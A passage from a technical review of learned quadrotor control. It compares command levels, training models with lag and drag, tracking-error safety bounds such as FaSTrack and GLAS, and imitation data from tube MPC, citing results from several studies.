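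Kaufmann and colleagues could not fly the rotor-thrust policies on the real aircraft because it had a communication delay of 60 ms. The thrust-and-rate policies had an average error of 8 cm on the slow random path and 53 cm on a racing path, compared with 60 cm and 201 cm for the velocity policies. Even the detailed simulator had predicted an error of only 1.2 cm for the thrust-and-rate policies on the slow path. The researchers attribute the larger real errors mainly to changing battery voltage, imperfect motor calibration and uneven mass.

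In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022), Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues instead varied the training model and always tested on real 28 g Crazyflie drones. Their networks commanded the motors directly, thrust and body rates, or thrust and attitude. For each of these three command levels, they trained three networks on every combination of three motor time constants (40, 80 and 120 ms) and three latencies (0, 15 and 20 ms). Each of the 81 networks made three flights of up to 20 seconds around a circle half a metre wide, 243 flights in all.

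Policies that output motor commands worked well only when the simulated motor lag and latency were close to the real values or somewhat larger. With zero training latency, they did worse than policies that output body rates or attitudes. Body-rate policies tolerated the widest range of training models. Attitude policies, which output the highest-level commands, did worst overall and flew for more than ten seconds only when trained with the longest motor time constant and a latency of at least 15 ms.

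This seems to contradict the idea that higher-level commands transfer better. Gronauer and colleagues blame the low update rate of the attitude networks, which ran at 25 Hz, while the body-rate networks ran at 50 Hz and the motor networks at 100 Hz. Holding each command adds an average delay of 20 ms at 25 Hz, compared with 5 ms at 100 Hz. They did not test the levels at a common rate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of command level from that of update rate.

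*AirGym* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later found a ranking similar to the one from 2022, except that the best command level depended on the task. The study trained policies in simulation on several tasks, using five levels of command from position to single-rotor thrusts. Policies using thrust-and-rate commands did well on every task and had the lowest hovering error. Policies using velocity commands hit targets more often, planned routes equally well, and learned route planning faster.

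Huang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of attitude commands to their encoding. Their networks output the attitude as a quaternion, a set of four numbers that represents the same attitude when every sign is flipped, so each situation has two correct outputs. Neither this problem nor a low update rate is inherent to attitude control. An acceleration command enters the cascade at the same level and avoids the sign problem, because each thrust vector can be written in only one way.

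They also tested how sensitive a single thrust-and-rate policy, frozen after training, was to individual errors while hovering. In four separate tests, they raised the inertia by 25%, slowed the motors to a time constant of 80 ms, cut the torque by 20%, and delayed the body-rate measurements by 20 ms. The simulated aircraft recovered from a brief push each time, with a height error below a millimetre. When they changed the throttle needed to hover by 20%, the aircraft settled 64 cm too low or 43 cm too high, depending on the direction of the change.

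The body-rate controller corrected errors in rotation, but no controller below the network did the same for thrust. A feedforward network has no integral term, so it typically needs a lasting height error to command extra thrust. Calibrating the hover throttle may be enough to fix this. The test covered only gentle hovering, and the same rotational errors could matter much more in a race.

### Evidence from imitation and from point masses

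Imitation-trained policies have been tested less systematically. Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, trained a network on optimal trajectories and flew it without an inner control loop. It completed real flights between hover points, but torques missing from their model accounted for a significant part of the gap between simulation and reality. A body-rate controller would have compensated for many of these torques before they affected the network.

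Policies that command the motors directly can still transfer well if the simulator is good enough. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) describes real flights of policies that command velocities, accelerations and motor thrusts. The motor policies settled on equal thrusts for all motors in simulation and unequal ones on the real drone, but the flights were stable.

*AM-Bench* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests policies trained by imitation, using scripted demonstrations on simulated flying robots with arms. One policy commanded the position of the gripper and left the controller to coordinate body and arm. The other commanded the positions of the body and every arm joint. With the same conventional controller, the gripper policy pushed a slider successfully in 63% of trials and the other policy in none. With a predictive controller, the gripper policy's success rate rose to 83%. These results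 support high-level commands for imitation, though on tasks where the hard part is coordinating an arm rather than flying fast.

For policies trained on a point mass, the software can also recover the target body rate that an acceleration command leaves out. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) estimates this rate from consecutive target attitudes and feeds it to the attitude controller. This greatly improved the response, and the aircraft reached its target attitudes with negligible delay in both simulation and real flight. Zhang and colleagues also flew their point-mass policies on a real quadrotor, at up to 4 m/s through cluttered corridors, after matching the range of latencies in training to that of the real aircraft.

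### GLAS and the virtual point mass

*GLAS* (Rivière, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) goes further by having the aircraft follow a simulated point mass. The researchers wanted several robots to reach their goals among obstacles without colliding, using only what each robot can sense nearby. A rule that reacts only to nearby objects can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle. A global planner with complete information can avoid this, but it is too slow to run on the robots.

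The global planner served as the expert. It computed trajectories for 4, 8 or 16 robots in random 8 m by 8 m arenas with an obstacle density of 10% or 20%. For every half second of each trajectory, the dataset pairs the planner's action with what that robot could have sensed: the direction to its goal, and the relative states of robots and obstacles within a fixed radius. For double integrators this gave 20 million data points. The method is behaviour cloning, and the paper leaves dataset aggregation to future work.

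The number of visible neighbours changes during a flight, so the network processes each neighbour separately with the same weights and adds up the results. It does the same for obstacles. A small final network combines the two sums with the goal direction and outputs an acceleration. Like the flocking networks, it can receive similar local observations that require different actions. The imitation error was larger with many robots than with many obstacles.

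The network's output $\pi$ does not go directly to the robot. A safety module $b$, a formula with no trainable parameters, pushes away from nearby objects, and the final command mixes the two:

$$u = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The weight $\alpha$ stays at or very near 1 when nothing is close. Near an object, a formula reduces it as far as safety requires. Rivière and colleagues trained the network through the mixed command $u$, so it learned to work with the safety module.

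The safety theorem uses a potential that becomes infinite at a collision. For robot $i$ and a nearby object $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, they define

$$h_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij} - r_{\text{safe}}}{r_{\text{sense}} - r_{\text{safe}}}, \qquad \psi_i = -\sum_j \ln h_{ij},$$

where $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the robot's radius and $r_{\text{sense}}$ is its sensing radius. A double integrator cannot change its velocity at once, so the proof also tracks how far each velocity $v_i$ is from a safe one:

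$$V = \sum_i \Big( k_p\,\psi_i + \tfrac12 \big\| v_i + k_p \nabla\psi_i \big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla\psi_i$ points towards nearby objects, so the safe velocity $-k_p\nabla\psi_i$ points away from them. Near an obstacle or another robot, the mixed command keeps $V$ from growing. Therefore $\psi_i$ stays finite, $h_{ij}$ never reaches zero, and the robots never collide with obstacles or each other.

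The theorem holds for continuous-time double integrators that start far enough apart. It also assumes that the safety module's acceleration can grow without bound as the gap closes. A quadrotor is not a double integrator because its response lags, and its thrust limit caps its acceleration.

In double-integrator simulations with up to 16 robots, the learned policy had a success rate 15 to 20% higher than that of a simple controller that flew towards the goal using the same safety module. With 32 robots, more than in any training example, the simple controller did better. Rivière and colleagues suspect that frequent pushes from other robots helped the simple controller escape traps.

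They then put the policy on Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotors. Its computation took 3.4 ms with one neighbour and 5.0 ms with three, so the drone's own microcontroller could run it 40 times a second. At each update, the drone does three things:

1. It computes the policy's acceleration from the sensed state.
2. It advances a double integrator by one step of 25 ms with that acceleration.
3. It passes the resulting position and velocity to a conventional nonlinear tracking controller, which makes the aircraft follow them.

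The network thus controls a simulated point mass, and the aircraft follows it. Although the policy outputs accelerations, it in effect sends position and velocity targets to the top of the cascade.

The paper does not specify whether each step starts from the previous simulated state or from the measured one. It is probably the simulated state, because if each step restarted from the measured state, a command of 1 m/s² would move the target velocity by only 0.025 m/s, and the tracking controller would have little to act on. If the simulated state does carry over and the network also reads it, the network and the point mass form the same closed loop as in training. Attitude lag then cannot destabilise that loop and only separates the aircraft from the point mass.

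The flocking test in AirSim had no such layer, so every delay in the aircraft's response affected the measurements fed back to the network. Simulating a virtual point mass for each vehicle and having the vehicles exchange the virtual states might have closed much of the gap at $K=4$, but nobody appears to have tried this. The virtual point masses would have to keep their accelerations within the aircraft's limits, or the real vehicles would fall behind them.

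Rivière and colleagues flew up to 12 quadrotors with up to three obstacles, including tests where the drones swapped positions through a narrow corridor, and measured positions with motion capture. They report that the policy worked well but give no tracking errors. The flights show that a point-mass policy can fly real drones through crowded spaces, but the theorem covers those drones only to the extent that they stay close to their virtual point masses.

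### Turning tracking error into a safety margin

A bound on tracking error makes "close" precise. Let $\hat p$ be the position of the simple model, $p$ that of the aircraft, and $E$ a distance that the two never exceed. If the simple model always stays at least $r + E$ from an obstacle at $o$, then

$$\|p - o\| \;\ge\; \|\hat p - o\| - \|p - \hat p\| \;\ge\; (r+E) - E = r .$$

The aircraft keeps the distance $r$, so the simple model's guarantee carries over. For two aircraft that each follow their own model, the models must keep a margin of $2E$ between them. In GLAS, this would mean raising $r_{\text{safe}}$ by $E$ for obstacles and by $2E$ for other robots. The result would still depend on the theorem holding for the virtual point masses.

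The difficult part is finding an $E$ that holds for every flight. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, compute it as a game in which a detailed model of the aircraft chases the simple planning model, with wind helping the planning model escape. The bound is the largest separation between the two when both play as well as possible. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) explains that only the worst case gives a guarantee, because nobody knows in advance what the planner will do.

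The computation happens before the flight, needs no map, and also produces the tracking controller that achieves the bound. In flight, the planner enlarges every obstacle by $E$ and plans with the simple model. The aircraft must use the computed controller only when its error nears the allowed limit.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper with the same main title, gave two quadrotor examples. In one, the simple model was a point that could change velocity instantly and move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The bound settled at about 0.9 m, and the simulated aircraft stayed within it in worst-case wind.

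Their other example, the relevant one for policies trained on point masses, had a quadrotor model track a double integrator with accelerations of up to 1 m/s² per axis, in wind of up to 0.2 m/s. The error bound never settled to a constant, so they had to use one that grows over the planning period. Its smallest value was 1.11 m, while the error in the simulated flight stayed below 0.45 m.

Much of the width of this bound may come from the aircraft model. Its published parameters give a total attitude lag of about 0.8 s, four times that of the hexacopter that Kamel and colleagues measured. The lack of convergence is harder to explain, because the modelled aircraft can tilt by 20 degrees and so accelerate at 3.6 m/s², well above the plan's 1 m/s². Chen, Herbert and colleagues list which pairs of models converge as an open question. The calculation for this pair took about 30 hours and 17 GB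 of memory, even after they split it into two smaller problems. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (2018) replaces the grid calculation with polynomial optimisation, which can scale better but finds only locally optimal solutions.

Another approach treats the tracking error as a disturbance on the simple model. The safety guarantee in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) requires the tracking controller to shrink this error exponentially. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to a double integrator with gravity and converts its accelerations into drone commands.

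Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, extend the argument to a learned policy. They train it on a model with position and velocity only, in which the aircraft takes any commanded tilt at once, and then add an attitude controller. If the policy is safe on the simple model with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is safe on the full one with probability at least

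$$1 - \delta - \frac{\Lambda}{1-q}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

$e_0$ is the initial attitude error, and $D$ bounds the sum of the expected changes in the commanded attitude during the flight. The attitude controller leaves a fraction $q$ of its error after each step, and a unit change in the command adds an error of $\beta$. $\Lambda$ measures how strongly attitude affects the next position and velocity.

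The more the commands change, the lower the bound. Unless they settle, $D$ keeps growing, and on a long flight the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Like the bound for inverse reinforcement learning, it is also uninformative for noise-free simulators.

The simulation by Rabiei and colleagues supports the trend but not the number. A planar quadrotor had to fly to a goal exactly on the edge of the forbidden zone, so any overshoot was a violation. They varied the attitude controller's natural frequency from 2 to 12 rad/s and its damping ratio from 0.2 to 1.0, with 100 starts for each setting. The policy caused violations only when the frequency was 5 rad/s or less and the damping ratio was 0.6 or less.

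### Where the margin runs out

Every tracking bound assumes that the aircraft has spare thrust and tilt to catch up with the simple model. The AirSim flocking test allowed commands of 3 m/s² per axis. With the 20-degree tilt limit from the FaSTrack example, an aircraft would have less than 20% in reserve, compared with more than 250% in that example. The low-level controller also needs a reserve to reject disturbances and track commands, which leaves a racing policy less thrust for speed. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) describes this need for a margin as an inherent limitation of an inner-loop controller.

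Saturation also depends on the vehicle. Wang and colleagues gave the same scripted gripper commands to several flying robots. On the slider task, a hexarotor that has to tilt to move sideways had a rotor saturation rate of 87%, compared with 10% for a robot that can tilt its rotors separately.

Fast manoeuvres cause trouble even below the thrust limit, because each abrupt change in the command starts a new tracking error. *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology* (2026) compares two safety filters on a chain of four integrators, which has the same structure as a quadrotor's dynamics after a change of variables. One filter solves a small optimisation problem at each instant, and its output has kinks. The kinks kept causing new tracking errors before the old ones had decayed, until the vehicle violated a safety limit. With the smooth filter, the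 errors decayed after the start and the vehicle stayed safe.

Slowing the simple model down can restore the guarantee. In *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024), a quadrotor tracks the velocities of a simple model around a cylinder, and one parameter sets how quickly the model may approach the cylinder. The quadrotor entered the forbidden zone when this parameter was high, but the same tracking controller kept it out at lower values.

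The aircraft model behind the bound can also be wrong. Chen, Herbert and colleagues assume that the model is exact and sensing is perfect. Close to surfaces, airflow changes the thrust. When Wang and colleagues added this ground effect to their simulator, the height error against a real flight fell from 1.9 cm to 1.0 cm near the ground. A centimetre is small compared with the 1.11 m bound, but it would matter for a tight one.

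Dense traffic may not leave enough room for these margins. With a bound of 1.11 m for each aircraft, two virtual point masses must stay more than 2.2 m apart, plus the size of the aircraft, but sixteen robots spread evenly over a GLAS arena are only about 2 m apart. A small drone would need a much tighter bound to fly there with a guarantee against collisions. Typical tracking errors of a few centimetres can't serve as that bound, because they don't limit the worst case.

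## Training on a better model

A tracking bound gets tighter when the aircraft follows its simple model more closely. One way to achieve that is to model more of the aircraft's behaviour before training, but it is not obvious how much is enough.

Most of the evidence comes from policies trained without an expert, by reinforcement learning or by following gradients through the simulator, so the results test the training model and not imitation. A policy that optimises its own score can learn commands that work only because the training model is wrong. An imitation policy is still affected by the model's errors, through the states it trains on and through an expert written for the wrong vehicle, but it learns to output roughly what its expert would and is not rewarded for exploiting those errors. The size of a performance loss in these studies therefore does not carry over to imitation, although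 the missing physics is the same.

### Lag and drag in a point mass

The best-known success with a simple model is *Back to Newton's Laws*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Its researchers trained a network to fly through obstacles using a depth camera. The network outputs a desired thrust acceleration, which the aircraft's flight controller turns into tilt and thrust. Their simulator has no rotating body. It delays each command by a fixed time $\tau$ and then smooths it. When the command jumps, the thrust does not react until $\tau$ has passed, and by a later time $t$ it has made a fraction

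$$1 - e^{-\lambda (t-\tau)}$$

of the change. This is the lag equation with $T_a = 1/\lambda$, plus a pure delay. The researchers recorded the roll and pitch of their real quadrotor and fitted $\lambda = 12$ per second and $\tau = 1/15$ s, which means 67 ms of delay and 83 ms of lag. After a sudden change in the command, the modelled aircraft has made 63% of the change after 150 ms and 95% after about 320 ms.

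These numbers mostly describe the attitude controller. Its proportional gain was 13, so if the body rotates at 13 times its attitude error, that error decays at a rate of 13 per second, close to the fitted 12. That would explain why the same values fitted a 0.6 kg drone, a 1.2 kg drone running PX4, and the simulated quadrotors in AirSim and Flightmare, as long as the gain stayed the same. The researchers found that the values also fitted changes in total thrust, although thrust is harder to measure in flight.

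For drag they used

$$a_{\text{drag}} = -\theta_1 \|v\|\,v - \theta_2\, v .$$

They replayed the commands from a real flight in the simulator and searched for the two coefficients that best reproduced the speed measured by GPS. Above 9 m/s, their aircraft with propeller guards had a drag of more than 5 m/s², so it had to tilt by about 27 degrees to keep its speed. Extrapolating to 20 m/s gives a drag of 11 m/s² if it grows linearly with speed and 25 m/s² if it grows quadratically.

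Drag also matters for estimating velocity. Some networks received no velocity measurement and had to infer velocity from images, attitude and their own earlier commands. The same commands produce different speeds under different drag, so a wrong drag coefficient would give a wrong estimate. The researchers trained with a range of coefficients around the fitted values.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar lag and linear drag into the point-mass model they used for their flights. They randomized the drag, the lag and the range of allowed actions at the start of each training episode. In a test where the aircraft flew to a position, its measured velocity closely followed the simulated one. The 4 m/s peak in cluttered corridors came from a simulated flight in Gazebo. They also flew the policy through real obstacles but did not report its speed.

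### Fast flight with a simple model

The drone in *Back to Newton's Laws* weighed 365 g, had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.6, and ran the network on a 21-dollar computer. It flew through a real forest at up to 20 m/s, compared with 10 m/s for the fastest earlier learned policy, which imitated a planner. The policy without velocity measurements never crashed in an indoor test of ten flights at each target speed of 4, 7 and 10 m/s. Six drones also swapped sides through a gate too narrow for all of them at once, without communicating. In training, the drones appeared to each other as moving spheres.

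The paper's 90% success rate, against 60% for the previous best method, was measured in simulators, not in the forest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the dynamics, because the earlier method also learned from an expert and output trajectories instead of accelerations. A separate robustness study varied the training gradients and the image resolution but not the lag or the drag, so the separate contributions of lag and drag are unknown.

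The task probably helped. The training loss penalised acceleration and jerk, which encouraged gentle commands, and lag distorts those least. The loss also compared the target velocity with an average over two seconds, so the policy could swerve or slow down without having to hit a particular point at a particular time. An error of a few centimetres does no harm when the nearest tree is a metre away.

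Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* that point-mass training reaches its limit at high speed and extreme tilt, where a tracking controller can no longer follow the policy's commands. They fitted a detailed quadrotor model to their aircraft and trained a network through it that outputs thrust and body rates. In simulation, their policy had a higher success rate and lower jerk than the other methods they tested. In real forests it reached 7.5 m/s, well below the 20 m/s reached with point-mass training. The two approaches were tested in different forests, so these speeds don't establish which is better, but they also aren't evidence that point-mass training has reached a limit.

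### How gradients pass through the model

Both forest policies learned by differentiating through the simulator, so their training depended on how each command affects every later state. In a simplified point mass with

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + v_t\,\Delta t,$$

the acceleration at step $i$ affects the position at a later step $k$ by

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a_i} = (k-i+1)\,\Delta t^2 .$$

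The effect grows in proportion to the time in between, because a change in velocity keeps moving the vehicle. Early commands therefore receive large gradients from obstacles that the drone meets many seconds later, and that its camera may not yet have been able to see. To counter this, *Back to Newton's Laws* multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\alpha \Delta t}$ at each step of the backward pass, with $\alpha = 0.92$ per second, which leaves the simulated flight unchanged. The table shows the effect of this decay, scaled so that one second without decay counts as 1.

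| Time between command and loss | Gradient without decay | Gradient with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 s | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 s | 2 | 0.32 |
| 5 s | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 s | 10 | 0.001 |

The training flights lasted 10 s. With decay, the strongest signal comes from about one second ahead. The decay deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate, but without it the policy learned more slowly and succeeded less often. With decay, the method needed about a tenth as many simulated steps as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not differentiate the simulator.

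Zhang and colleagues compared four models: a plain point mass, a point mass with lag and drag, a tilting body that reaches any commanded body rate instantly, and the full rigid body with drag. They found that policies learned fastest on the point masses, but their curves show each policy's score on the model it trained on, so this result does not measure transfer. The policies output accelerations on the point masses and thrust with body rates on the other two models, so part of the difference in learning speed may come from the command level.

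Training on a better model may take less computation than those curves suggest. In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, training on a full quadrotor took about as many simulated steps as training on a point mass. Each step took much longer to compute, so training time rose from 10 to 137 minutes on a single GPU. That is still short enough to weaken the case for a point mass when a fast quadrotor simulator is available, though the argument that a point mass makes the expert easier to design still holds.

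### Motor lag and on-off commands

Even a rigid-body model can be too simple. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly simulated quadrotors along smooth looping paths. Each policy set total thrust and torques directly, with no lower-level controller. They trained one policy on a plain rigid body, which produces any commanded torque instantly, and another on a model that added a first-order motor lag and limits on motor speed. They also automatically tuned a classical controller's gains on each model. They tested all four controllers on the model with motors, in 1,000 flights each, with a maximum possible reward of 15.

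| Controller | Tuned or trained on | Reward | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | rigid body only | 2.9 | 0.86 m | 1.70 rad |
| Network | rigid body with motors | 13.1 | 0.16 m | 0.24 rad |
| Classical | rigid body only | 12.7 | 0.23 m | 0.60 rad |
| Classical | rigid body with motors | 12.6 | 0.18 m | 0.41 rad |

The network that had never trained with motors failed almost completely. A random heading would give a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 rad, so this network had practically no control of its heading. A network trained in the same way had a position error of only 0.12 m on a rigid body without motors, so good performance on the training model again did not predict the failure.

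Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the network had learned "bang-bang" control, which switches between extreme commands faster than the motors can follow. They did not test this, but it is plausible because their reward penalised errors in position, heading, velocity and rotation without penalising abrupt changes in the commands. The classical controller had far less freedom to exploit instant torques because it computes its commands from a fixed formula with a handful of gains.

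A network trained to imitate the classical controller would probably have avoided most of the failure, because that controller's commands still worked after the motors were added. Imitating an expert whose commands jump between their limits, as the flocking expert's do at AirSim's control rate, would bring the failure back. An expert that avoids such jumps can therefore partly make up for a poor training model.

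Errors in the parameters did much less damage than leaving the motors out of the model. In a separate test, Kunapuli and colleagues varied the simulated mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 20%. A network trained without variation had a position error of 0.12 m, and training with variation hardly reduced the error. *RAPTOR* (2025) also reports that, on real quadrotors, delays and other firmware artefacts hurt transfer more than wrong parameters did.

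### Chasing a moving target

The fairest direct comparison of a point mass and a quadrotor as training models comes from *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, in which a simulated drone has to catch another one. The drone knows its own velocity and attitude and the direction to the intruder, but not the distance. It succeeds if it comes within 0.3 m of the intruder within 12 seconds. The paper trains policies on both models with the same gradient method and the same outputs (a thrust vector and a heading), ten times with different random seeds, and tests them all on the full quadrotor model.

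The policies trained on quadrotor dynamics caught more intruders than those trained on the point mass, by an average of 37% when the intruder flew ellipses, 33% on spirals and 31% on figure-eights. These are probably percentage points, since at intruder speeds up to 8 m/s the quadrotor-trained policies caught about 60% of intruders and the point-mass policies about 30%. The quadrotor-trained policies also used less acceleration and jerk in their successful chases.

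The point mass was a reasonably strong baseline. It included drag, and the researchers randomised its lag between 83 and 200 ms and its delay between 10 and 40 ms. If the gains of the quadrotor's attitude controller act on angular acceleration, as their size suggests, the controller's lag is about 180 ms, which is within the randomised lag range. The researchers also chose the loss weights by training policies on the point mass and testing them on the quadrotor, which should have favoured the point-mass policies.

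The remaining difference is in how the thrust changes. The point-mass model smooths the whole thrust vector at a single rate. On the quadrotor, the length of the vector follows the motors, with a time constant of 19 ms, while its direction changes only as the body rotates. This difference matters more at large tilts. An intruder flying a circle of 6 m radius at 8 m/s accelerates at 10.7 m/s², and a drone matching that turn has to tilt by 47 degrees and keep changing the direction of the tilt. This is a likely explanation, but the study did not remove the effects one at a time.

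The 30-point advantage is also probably close to the best case. The quadrotor-trained policies were tested on the same model they were trained on, so they faced no mismatch. A real aircraft would differ from both models, and the study included no real flights.

### Tight clearances

A model with tilt but no lag in its body rates falls between these two. Tan and colleagues trained on such a model, without drag, at horizontal speeds of up to about 1 m/s. They compared 100 flights in their training simulator with the same flights in Gazebo under PX4. The velocity-tracking cost rose by only 13%, from 0.068 to 0.077, but the average maximum intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97 mm.

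The two numbers are consistent because the training method allowed the policy to pass so close to obstacles that small tracking errors were enough to take it across their boundaries. Tan and colleagues trained another policy on the same dynamics with a fixed penalty for getting close. It kept a clearance of at least 0.67 m in 95% of flights, enough that errors of a few centimetres would not have caused a collision. Distances are measured from the aircraft's centre of mass, so a real aircraft's body would touch an obstacle well before its centre did. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training.

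On the real quadrotor, a tenth of the test cases produced no intrusions. In a tighter course of 12 legs, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m, the drone reached every waypoint but went up to 8 cm into one virtual obstacle. For slow flight among large obstacles, a safety margin of perhaps 10 to 20 cm beyond the size of the aircraft would have covered every observed intrusion. This estimate comes from about a hundred flights and is not a worst-case bound.

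Some tasks have no room for such a margin. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor 10 cm high to fly through a swinging opening 25 cm high, which leaves 7.5 cm above and below if it crosses level and centred. They also assumed instant body rates and no drag but included a delay of about 35 ms between sensing and acting. The policy succeeded in 99.3% of flights in the training simulator, 81% in a more detailed simulator and eight of ten on the real aircraft.

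In both real failures, the aircraft hit the bottom edge, by an estimated 4.6 cm and 9.3 cm. A constant thrust error could cause this, because no controller below a thrust-and-rate policy corrects the height. If the rotors produce 5% too little thrust near hover, the aircraft sinks 6 cm in half a second, and the policy loses sight of the opening just before crossing. Bianco and colleagues varied the thrust by up to 10% in training, but drew a new error at each of the 60 steps per second. Over half a second, these errors average to about 1%, so the policy had little practice with a constant shortfall. Drawing one error per flight would have been a better test.

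Bianco and colleagues blame a mixture of dynamics, perception and the mechanism that moves the gap, but their flights cannot separate these causes. With only ten flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The drop in the detailed simulator, over 100 flights, is better evidence that the training model was too simple for this task. *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps* (2026) also uses a tilting model for gaps, on the grounds that point masses had proved sufficient for agile flight but had not been tested where position and attitude have to match closely.

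### Which omissions matter for which tasks

The training model should include lag and delay for almost any task. The point-mass policies that flew real aircraft in these studies were all trained with some lag, and adding it takes one extra equation and a short calibration flight. Drag can be left out at around 1 m/s, but it is necessary at the speeds flown through forests, especially if the network has to estimate its own velocity.

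Modeling the body's tilt matters when the quadrotor needs large, rapidly changing accelerations, as in a chase, or when it has to fit through an opening. A point mass with calibrated lag is enough for avoiding trees with room to spare. Motor lag needs its own equation mainly when the network commands torques or individual rotors. If the network commands accelerations, the measured attitude lag already includes most of the motor lag. A short period of further training can close part of any remaining gap. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a policy that followed a figure-eight poorly on a larger quadrotor improved greatly within a few updates.

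The AirSim flocking test is closest to the gentle end of this range, so lag and delay are probably the most important omissions from the retuned point-mass model of Tolstaya and colleagues. With the 67 ms delay and 83 ms lag that fitted AirSim in the later work, a vehicle would be about 0.4 m/s slower than their point mass after 0.36 s at the command limit, close to the earlier estimate for a lag of 0.19 s. These values would need checking because their quadrotors may have used a different attitude gain, but training on a model with lag and delay would take little more computation than before.

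For imitation, however, a better model changes only the states in the dataset, not how the expert labels them. A gradient-trained policy adjusts its commands to the lag because the lag affects its loss, but an imitation policy keeps copying commands meant for a vehicle that responds instantly, unless the expert's formula changes too.

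## The choice of training data

A builder can improve an imitation dataset by including states closer to those the quadrotor will reach in use, or by taking commands from an expert that uses more information about the quadrotor. The main choices differ in which error they reduce and what resources they require.

| Training data | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful flights of the simple model | copying error | contains nothing about how the target behaves |
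| Scarce flights of an accurate model | distribution shift on the target | slow simulation, so fewer data and a larger copying error |
| Flights with disturbances, or extra states sampled around a flight | copying error away from the expert's path | many demonstrations, or an expert that needs a bound on the disturbances |
| Flights of many vehicles with different parameters | sensitivity to a wrong parameter | the network may have to give one command to vehicles that need different ones |
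| Simple flights first, accurate ones last | copying error, then distribution shift on the target | a second simulator, and the risk of forgetting |

The AirSim test compared the top two rows. With three or four exchanges, the networks trained on AirSim data did better, even though they had only a tenth as much data. Those networks were small, so that may have been enough. Having so little data would probably hurt a larger network more, such as one that reads camera images.

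### Sampling states from a tube

A builder can also use the data from each flight more efficiently. Tagliabue and How (2023) copy a predictive controller from as little as one demonstration in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*. They use sampling augmentation, a method they introduced earlier with two colleagues in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*.

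The expert is a robust tube controller. It works with a linear model of the aircraft,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics near hover. The disturbance $w_t$ can take any value within a known bound, and it stands for wind, errors in the model and the network's own copying errors. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a bound on $w$ that covers what the aircraft will meet in use.
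2. Compute a feedback gain $K$ and the tube, which is the set of deviations that the aircraft can never leave under this gain, whatever the disturbance does within its bound.
3. At each step of a demonstration, plan a path $\bar x$ and commands $\bar u$ for an undisturbed aircraft, staying far enough from every limit to leave room for the tube.
4. Fly the command $u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$ and record it.
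5. Pick extra states $x^+$ inside the tube around the plan and label each with $u^+ = \bar u + K(x^+ - \bar x)$.
6. Train the network on the recorded and the extra pairs together.

With a single state variable, the edge of the tube is the plateau from the recursion for imitation errors, and here it determines where the network needs data.

Labelling an extra state takes one matrix multiplication, whereas recording a new state requires solving another optimisation problem. Tagliabue and How put a box around the tube and sampled the box in two ways. Dense sampling takes every corner, which adds $2^8 = 256$ states per step for their model with eight state variables. Sparse sampling takes the centre of each face, which adds 16.

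The extra states matter because an undisturbed flight hardly leaves its plan, so it contains little information about how strongly to correct a deviation. Samples on opposite sides of the plan show the network how the command should change along each axis, which is the gain $K$. The example of Simchowitz and colleagues is hard because its training data lack exactly this information.

### Results under wind and model error

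Tagliabue and How trained networks in simulation to fly a seven-second figure of eight. They then tested the networks under a constant force of 25% to 30% of the aircraft's weight and, separately, with drag coefficients that differed from those in training. A flight succeeded if it stayed within the state limits throughout. The cost gap is the relative difference between the network's tracking cost and the expert's. "Random forces" means that they applied random forces to the simulated aircraft during the demonstrations. They call this domain randomisation, although the aircraft's parameters stayed the same.

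| Training data | Demonstrations until all flights succeeded (force / drag) | Final success under force | Cost gap (force / drag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | never / 18 | 0% | 23% / 37% |
| DAgger | never / 9 | 98% | 14% / 2.9% |
| Behaviour cloning, random forces | 15 / 14 | 99% | 6.8% / 8.5% |
| DAgger, random forces | 20 / 9 | 99% | 6.7% / 2.8% |
| DAgger, samples from a region 5% the size of the tube | never / 2 | 83% | 22% / 2.7% |
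| Either method, sparse tube samples | 1 / 1 | about 100% | 6% / 2.8% |

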